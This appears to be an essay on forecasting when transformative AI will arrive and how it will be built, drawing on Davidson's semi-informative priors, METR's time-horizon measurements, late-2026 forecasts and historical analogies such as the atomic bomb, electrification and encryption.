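Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Such software might cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but the definition covers only its capabilities, not its effects. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and that nobody has built AGI. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is, as of 2021.

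He starts with a rule that the mathematician Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The same calculation gives about a 20 per cent chance of success by the end of 2036.

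This is too high because the rule has an absurd starting point. Before any failures, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, odds that almost no ambitious research project has.

Davidson therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20 per cent. These formulas use Davidson's preferred setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate.

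He then consults four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
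| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The most informative class relies on eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that he picked successful fields, and he tries to correct for this with his cautious figure. For transformative technologies, he assumes two past cases, the same number Karnofsky used. The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method, which would be suspect if it predicted many transformative inventions every decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

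Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. His best guess gives a chance of AGI by the end of 2036 of 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 per cent, and his range gives 1.5 to 8.9 per cent.

The starting date makes little difference. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the central figure only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2 per cent if every year counts equally. But ancient societies made little technical progress, and when Davidson weights each year by its progress, the figure is 3.1 per cent. The first-trial probability is so low that a long run of failures is expected, so adding or removing some failures changes the estimate little.

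The definition of a trial affects the estimate more. If each 1 per cent increase in the field's accumulated research effort is a trial, the central estimate rises to 8 per cent, because AI research has grown unusually fast. If a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system, the estimate rises to 15 per cent. Davidson combines these versions and gives 10 per cent initial weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. His final estimate is 8 per cent by 2036 (range 1 to 18) and 20 per cent by 2100 (range 5 to 35).

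Decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1/300 chance that it would be built in the first year. After 64 years without AGI, they should have raised the 20 per cent only to 23 per cent. Davidson concludes that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 per cent must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

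Davidson's model requires a probability of success on the "first trial", and its answer depends largely on that choice. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model, calls the model useless on the grounds that it makes no sense to talk about such a probability. The commenter is right that the choice is a matter of judgement, but a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of success within a century of serious effort, and people can at least argue about whether that is reasonable.

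Another commenter, responding to *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, notes that the same prior should work for other unrealised technologies, such as mind reading. Molecular assemblers show why this is a problem. If we give them a first-trial probability of 1/300 and start counting in 1986, they have 40 failed years by the end of 2026 and a 10/349, or 2.9 per cent, chance of success in the next ten. AGI, with 70 failed years, has a 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, chance. So the yearly version of the model makes assemblers slightly more likely than AGI by 2036. We could give assemblers a lower first-trial probability because they never had a large, well-funded research field, but this requires another judgement about how serious the effort was.

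Events since 2021 have pushed Davidson's estimate in opposite directions. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Higher spending raises the estimate in the versions that count computing power. But each year without AGI lowers it, and Davidson calculated that his overall figure would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

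An estimate that falls while AI systems improve rapidly is clearly missing something. Davidson deliberately left out how close AI was to AGI and how fast it was approaching, though he acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence. He offered the result as a starting point to be updated. In 2021 it was a good answer to people who dismissed AGI because earlier efforts had failed. In late 2026, it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast without accounting for what we have since learned from AI systems.

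### What people predicted about AI

AI researchers' own predictions are another reason to doubt whether the technology will arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI comparable to humans. More than a third of those timelines put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so experts agreed with one another about as little as non-experts did. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those still pending.

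Armstrong and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting when AI will arrive makes a single guess and may wait decades for the result.

In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, who were leading experts, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were generalising from their own success. Computers could already do calculations that only very able people could manage, so it was natural to assume that understanding a sentence would be easier. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues reported that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks in the proposal. Today's AI models do use language fluently, as the organisers thought machines could, but this took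 over half a century longer than they expected.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake when he claimed in 1965 that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which they now handle well. He was right that this ambiguity was a major obstacle and that the optimism of the time would fade. When Armstrong shared the paper online, a reader objected that Dreyfus was included because he turned out to be partly right, which would make outsiders look better than they are. The objection is fair for the case studies, but it doesn't affect the 95 dated predictions.

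Armstrong and colleagues, like Ord, distinguish grind from insight, and regard only grind as fairly predictable. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote. They ask how anyone could predict when somebody would solve it, and argue that AI forecasts would be much less reliable if AI required such breakthroughs.

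The record is therefore good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to think that AI will never arrive, because many of the failed predictions were about things that AI systems later did.

### How much doubt is left in 2026

How much doubt remains about whether transformative AI will be built depends on the definition. If AI only has to matter as much as electricity or the internet, little doubt remains, and even Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, expect it to be transformative in that sense. Davidson defines AGI much more strictly, as software that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task, so one persistent weakness could keep the question open for years. METR's disappointing experience with evaluations designed by AI suggests that judgement is still such a weakness.

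It is also still uncertain whether AI will meet Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI. It has come closest to meeting the scientific test, since it can now contribute to major mathematical proofs and speed up AI research. But that test requires AI to work unaided, and developing most technologies also requires physical experiments. AI is further from meeting the employment test, because many of the jobs it covers involve physical work. And a technology can work long before it is cheap enough for wide use, as fusion shows.

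The reasons for doubt have changed since Davidson wrote. In 2021 a sceptic could reasonably say that nobody knew whether machines could do advanced intellectual work, but that position is now very hard to defend. Progress could still stall before AI's judgement becomes reliable, governments could stop it, or AI could spread without changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cases of restraint are more relevant to these doubts than to the old one, because people can only hold back a technology that is possible.

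This change can have a large effect on overall risk. Suppose someone accepted Davidson's 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and thought that AGI, if built, would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Their estimate of the overall risk was 0.4 per cent. If they now give AGI a 60 per cent chance by the same date (an invented figure), that estimate rises more than sevenfold, to 3 per cent, although their estimate of the conditional risk hasn't changed. Even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2036 could only raise the overall risk to 5 per cent, so any further increase would have to come from a higher conditional risk.

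## What if nobody knows when it will arrive?

The date when transformative AI arrives determines how long there is to prepare and which part of a past technology's history resembles the present. Someone who expects it in 2028 may therefore need different historical comparisons from someone who expects it in 2045, even if both are certain it is coming. A lesson from the atomic bomb in 1933, 1939, 1942 or 1946 applies to AI only if AI has reached the matching stage. People who don't know when a technology will arrive can't be sure which stage it has reached.

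### From "moonshine" to the bomb

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched his idea of a chain reaction. He patented it in 1934. Fission was discovered at the end of 1938. The United States committed fully to building a bomb in September 1942 and tested the first one in July 1945. It proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949.

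Nobody in 1933 could have predicted when the atomic bomb would arrive, and even after the United States had built one, it misjudged when the Soviet Union would. American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953, but the Soviet programme took about half as long as expected.

| Year | What people knew | A lesson for AI | When the lesson would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | A chain reaction was conceivable, but nobody had a material for it | An eminent scientist's dismissal proves little | The decisive discovery is still missing |
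| 1939 | Fission was real, and physicists were publishing on it | A few researchers can slow a field by withholding results | A handful of people hold the results that matter |
| 1942 | A bomb looked feasible, given enough money and plant | Fear of a rival can outweigh doubts about the weapon | The route is fairly clear and rivals may be on it |
| 1946 | The bomb worked, and one country had it | Rivals resist controls that would preserve the leader's advantage | One side has the finished technology |

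Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can easily slide from one period of nuclear history to another. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story of Rutherford, Szilard and Robert Oppenheimer's later recognition that the work could serve good or ill, and then place AI "at a similar stage", which could mean 1933 or 1945. They compare today's spending with the Manhattan Project and today's chips with uranium. They also expect a standoff in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They model this on mutual assured destruction, which requires two nuclear powers and so could not have existed before 1949. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* observes that experts and officials regularly draw lessons for superintelligence from both the Manhattan Project and the brief American nuclear monopoly that followed it.

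Mixing the stages of nuclear history is sometimes reasonable, because AI is at more than one stage. Companies already sell AI systems, which resemble the bomb after 1945, but superintelligence is still a prediction, as the bomb was before the war. Controls on chips require only that chips matter now, while the argument about sabotage also depends on the prediction about superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for sabotage: Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the potential attacker already had the bomb and knew what a rival would gain by building one, and still did not attack. A government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project, however, might not know whether the project was two years from superintelligence or twenty.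 Hatz found that the favoured nuclear comparisons have moved to later periods over time, but AI may not have moved through the stages at the same pace.

### Acting before the need is obvious

Szilard is the best-known example of someone who saw a dangerous technology coming and tried to do something about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Katja Grace to study his efforts and find out whether the story was true, and its *New report* (2015) summarises her study. Szilard correctly foresaw a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and its possible importance in a war with Germany.

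Szilard's actions achieved much less. It isn't clear why he patented the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace raised this with the historian, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. Szilard may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to interest the military in it, but Grace concludes that the patent did neither.

Szilard's later campaign to persuade physicists not to publish went better. They withheld many sensitive results, and his example seems to have encouraged others to keep secrets too. But the effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons released in fission, and its publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. Overall, Grace judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

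He also persuaded Albert Einstein to write a famous letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace doubts this, because the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the programme's later acceleration.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general dilemma about timing. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the harm is clear, industry and daily life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

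In the 1880s, companies strung electric wires above New York's streets, until a series of deaths caused a public outcry. Moving the lines underground meant switching off most of the city's electricity for a while in 1889 and 1890. This late correction worked partly because people could still light their New Year's celebrations with candles and gas. A technology would be harder to control once it had replaced what people used before.

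Szilard's experience shows that early control can be harder than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Szilard foresaw the danger, but he couldn't prove it was real or control what other physicists did. Uncertainty about dates adds another difficulty, because a strict rule for AI in 2026 might be the last chance to act if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but a premature guess about an unfamiliar technology if it arrives in 2045. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, which is sensible when nobody knows the date but won't help if the harm itself is irreversible.

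### Forty years from the dynamo to the factory

Some writers doubt that a technology as general as AI has a date of arrival. In *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: AI methods are invented, useful products are developed, people or firms decide to adopt them, and their use spreads through society. They argue that the last stages take decades, even if methods are invented quickly.

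Their main evidence is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners gained little from installing electricity alone. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines, hired and trained people differently, and gave workers more autonomy.

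AI has had delays too. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to anticipate. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed people at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Developers can let a program lose a million games of chess without harm, but they can't let cars crash that often in order to learn.

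Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But most people used AI so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, raising productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. This implies a gain of about a quarter in the hours when people used it. The figures are more than two years old and AI has improved enormously since, so they illustrate the difference between trying a technology and depending on it better than they measure AI's present effect.

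The forty-year lag may not be typical either. An IMF (2025) article judges that productivity gains from information technology were unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effects of steam. It suggests that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies, but warns against expecting an immediate payoff. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and, like the microscope, an aid to invention. It could therefore raise productivity in research as well as in ordinary work, but they too expect this to take a long time.

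*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right, and it matters most for risk, because a technology can do great harm before many people have adopted it. The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing it. Electrification, which required factory owners to rearrange their workshops, is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon AI might change most jobs, but a poor one to how soon a single developer's system could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would resist this distinction, since they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. Much of the dispute over pace depends on whether they are right.

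AI has spread quickly within AI companies. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's research was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who report these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take them to mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, somewhat less than the doubling Cotra inferred. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, AI has changed the pace of work in at least one industry in far less than forty years, though that industry is the one best placed to use it.

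Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but they treat the obstacles as things to study and perhaps remove. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether testing could be made faster. This makes their position more persuasive but the history of electricity less useful for predicting dates. If people can remove the obstacles, nobody should expect the delay to be the same from one technology to the next.

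### How often technology jumps

Some technologies have improved abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search through 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. The researchers extended each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. In ten cases, the advance represented more than a century of progress at that rate.

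Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. The earlier improvement was two doublings in a thousand years, and the bomb added roughly eleven more, which would have taken over 5,000 years at the old rate.

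About a third of the trends contained a jump of more than a century. This probably overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose many trends that people already suspected of jumping. Even in this sample, large jumps averaged only 0.001 per trend per year, which gives any one trend about a 2 per cent chance of a large jump in twenty years. The two AI trends were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out, and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead.

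Most of these jumps are compatible with slow diffusion. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in the same year, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods might improve just as suddenly, and deny only that the economy would change immediately as a result. The bomb was different because its only customer was a government ready to use it.

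A jump can also come from steady progress. Aircraft improved for sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first flight without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone watching trends in rocketry could have foreseen a similar jump, which came when missiles reached intercontinental range. AI could follow this pattern if firms can hand over whole jobs only once a system is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Reliability might then improve for years with modest economic effects before crossing that threshold in many jobs at around the same time.

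### Measuring how fast AI is improving

METR's time horizon is the closest thing AI has to such a trend. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it, leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the horizon would have been about six hours.

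The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. As of a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The error matters less for forecasting dates, because at 3.6 months per doubling a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

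However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the tenfold increase in AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The easier stretch accounts for part of the earlier trend, but leading models had passed it by March 2025, so it can't explain why growth has been faster since.

A more serious doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people on one task that required judgement, scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths it derives from benchmark scores are 33 times those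 observed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend as the benchmarks, it would lag by about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be wrong by much more than a year and a half.

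### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters who have seen much of the same evidence still disagree about dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

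Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" is less demanding: an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Digg reported in November that Legg thought it had a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally estimated the chance at 65 per cent.

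The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

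Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Legg and Erdil might both be right, because minimal AGI could exist in 2027 and full automation could take until 2040. Lifland and colleagues disagree with Erdil more directly, because AI that can automate all white-collar work would be at least close to the level Erdil thinks unlikely before 2029. None of these milestones is transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, which requires the effects as well as the ability. Anyone persuaded by the diffusion argument would add years to all of them.

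The agreement among the shorter forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their change of mind. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that it also led him to expect the full automation of AI research sooner. People who revise their views because of the same largely redacted report could all be wrong for the same reason. Davidson has become only moderately more confident that automated research would keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. He calls that outcome "far from inevitable".

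### A separate risk for each date

Given this spread, it is better to estimate the risk separately for each possible date than to settle on a single date. The figures below are invented, for a case in which transformative AI is certain to arrive in one of three years.

| Arrival | Probability | Conditional risk of catastrophe | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.5 | 10% | 5.0% |
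| 2035 | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2045 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 6.9% |

The overall risk is 6.9 per cent. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the technology never arrived, and the other probabilities shrank in proportion, it would fall to 6.2 per cent.

Averaging the possible arrival dates first, then estimating the risk for the average date, gives too low an answer. The average is the middle of 2033, and a straight line between the risks for 2028 and 2035 gives about 6.1 per cent for that date. The true figure is higher because the risk in this example falls quickly at first and slowly later, by about 0.7 percentage points a year before 2035 and 0.3 after. Averaging the dates also hides the fact that nearly three quarters of the risk comes from arrival in 2028, when a plan designed for 2033 would be five years late.

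The example assumes that later arrival is safer because it allows more time for safety research and for institutions to adapt, but that isn't certain. By 2045 many more developers might have enough computing power to build a dangerous system, and progress might be more sudden. If the three conditional risks were reversed, to 2, 5 and 10 per cent, the overall risk would be 4.5 per cent, and the earliest date would no longer account for most of it.

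History can inform these conditional risks, but which cases are most relevant depends on the arrival date. An arrival in 2028 would leave about two years, less than the Americans needed to get from full commitment to a working atomic bomb. There would be little time to create new institutions, so the most relevant cases would be those in which existing organisations had to manage a fast-moving project under pressure, as in 1942 to 1945.

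If transformative AI arrived in 2035, there would be about nine years to prepare. Governments took eleven years to go from the Baruch Plan to the founding of the IAEA in 1957, and American engineers and insurers took fifteen to go from Edison's first power station to a national electrical code in 1897. Studying those histories would help identify what caused the delays, because a comparable body for AI would have to form faster unless existing efforts gave it a head start.

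If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, institutions like these could be in place by then. The history of electrification would be much more relevant, because firms would have had time to reorganise around weaker forms of AI. But an arrival that late might also mean that today's methods had stalled and researchers had found something new. In that case, the best match for 2026 could be 1933, before the decisive discovery had been made.

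## What if nobody knows how it will be built?

Analysts who don't know how a technology will be built can't be sure which past technology to compare it with. The method determines what the builders need and might run short of, how easily outsiders can see them at work, how easily others can copy the result, and how it can go wrong.

The atomic bomb and the Morris worm differ in all these respects. Even builders with a stolen bomb design needed enormous factories to make the enriched uranium or plutonium. The Morris worm was a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988, disabling thousands of computers. He needed only a computer and an idea, nobody saw him working, and the program did far more damage than he seems to have intended. The history of controlling bombs is little help in controlling worms, and whether AI is more like a bomb or a worm depends on how people build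 it.

### A fixed goal and an open one

The builders of the atomic bomb knew from physics what they were trying to make. Martin and Halina explain in their 2019 essay, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, that physicists knew before the project began that enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, would explode. The remaining problems were hard but clear. The project had to separate uranium-235 from the far more abundant uranium-238, or make plutonium, and then find a way to detonate the material. After the first test in 1945, everyone involved knew it had succeeded.

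AI researchers in 2019 had no fixed goal or agreed method. Nobody had a theory of how people or animals reason flexibly, and researchers couldn't agree on a test that would show when a machine had general intelligence. Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project.

The method for building the bomb was less settled than this contrast suggests. The Americans built plants to enrich uranium in several ways, and reactors to make plutonium, because they couldn't tell which would work. In 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb. But every method led to the same kind of weapon, and physicists could estimate how much material it would need.

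There is still no agreed theory of intelligence, but this has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the general performance of language models improves predictably as developers use more computing power. Companies could therefore plan and raise money for larger models without fully understanding why the method worked. They still had no fixed goal. AI has had no counterpart to the 1945 test, no event that led everyone to agree that general intelligence, let alone transformative AI, had arrived.

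### The routes people expected

For several decades, many researchers expected to build intelligence by writing out rules of logic and a very large store of facts by hand. The best-known attempt, Cyc, began in 1984 and employed people to enter everyday knowledge. The scarce input is the time of people who can write the rules. Outsiders would find the work hard to detect and the result easy to copy, so the natural comparison is with other software. Such a system fails in cases its developers didn't foresee, but they can read the rules to find out why.

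Researchers could emulate a brain by scanning it in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, without needing rules or a theory. The closest precedent is the Human Genome Project, a large public effort whose progress anyone could track by how much of the sequence was finished. In 2024 scientists published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a working simulation requires more than a wiring diagram. This route would probably give plenty of warning, because researchers would simulate a mouse brain before a human one.

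In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a route that could be much faster, which he called an "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. This resembles a nuclear chain reaction. Alan Turing had used that comparison in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above its critical size, in which one stray neutron sets off a growing disturbance. If the missing ingredient were an insight about programming, a small team might set off such an explosion on ordinary computers, with nobody outside aware of it and little time to correct a mistake.

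Companies took the route of scaled learning. Developers choose a general learning method and spend heavily on data and computing power. They need large data centres, which outsiders can see, but the product is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy. The resulting system can fail in ways its developers don't expect, because they didn't write its rules and can't simply read them.

Large language models overturned several expectations. They picked up much of common sense from text, so nobody had to enter it by hand, and building them didn't require copying a brain. The leading projects are also much easier to see than a small team with a clever program would have been. But these models don't rule out Good's intelligence explosion, and may have provided a way to start one.

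### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since METR estimates that research at Anthropic was going only about twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and doesn't regard that step as inevitable.

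Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common way to estimate this using a ratio, r. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also increase the research effort, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and peters out if it is below. The comparable quantity in a reactor is the number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The chain reaction analogy therefore identifies a mechanism that people can look for in AI.

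Estimates of r may be too high. Some algorithms are much more useful in very large training runs, so part of their apparent benefit comes from growth in computing power. During a sudden explosion, computing power would stay roughly constant. In an example with invented figures, Davidson supposes that a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. With only the 2025 computing budget, the new algorithms would give a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but in this example it lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, too low for an explosion.

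Fermi's team could count neutrons as they built the first reactor and predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Outsiders don't have the data to make a similar prediction about AI, and Davidson wants companies to publish that data.

### Vermeer's four cases

While transformative AI could still be built in several ways, it makes little sense to pick one precedent in advance. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, instead describes the conditions under which each of four precedents would fit: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to borrow from how governments or scientists had governed them.

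In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer observes that efforts to stop the spread focused on things inspectors can monitor, such as fissionable material and weapons tests, because a leaked secret can't be taken back.

The internet developed in almost the opposite way. The American government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but it let researchers design the network and transferred the infrastructure to private companies in 1995. Giving up this control was easier because the early internet posed no obvious danger to life.

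Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades, the United States classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad got them anyway, and American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The weaker versions permitted for export also left security holes, some of which were discovered as late as 2023.

Biologists in the 1970s did better. They feared that microbes with recombined DNA might spread cancer, so they voluntarily halted some experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the research could continue. Scientists never reached a similar agreement about editing human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations, and other researchers who knew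 of the work did not stop it.

Vermeer concludes that the right historical model for governing AI depends on how dangerous AI is and what it takes to build. If AI poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical things that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful model. If AI poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but takes few resources to build, genetic engineering is the better model, and the history of encryption is a reason not to rely on restricting software.

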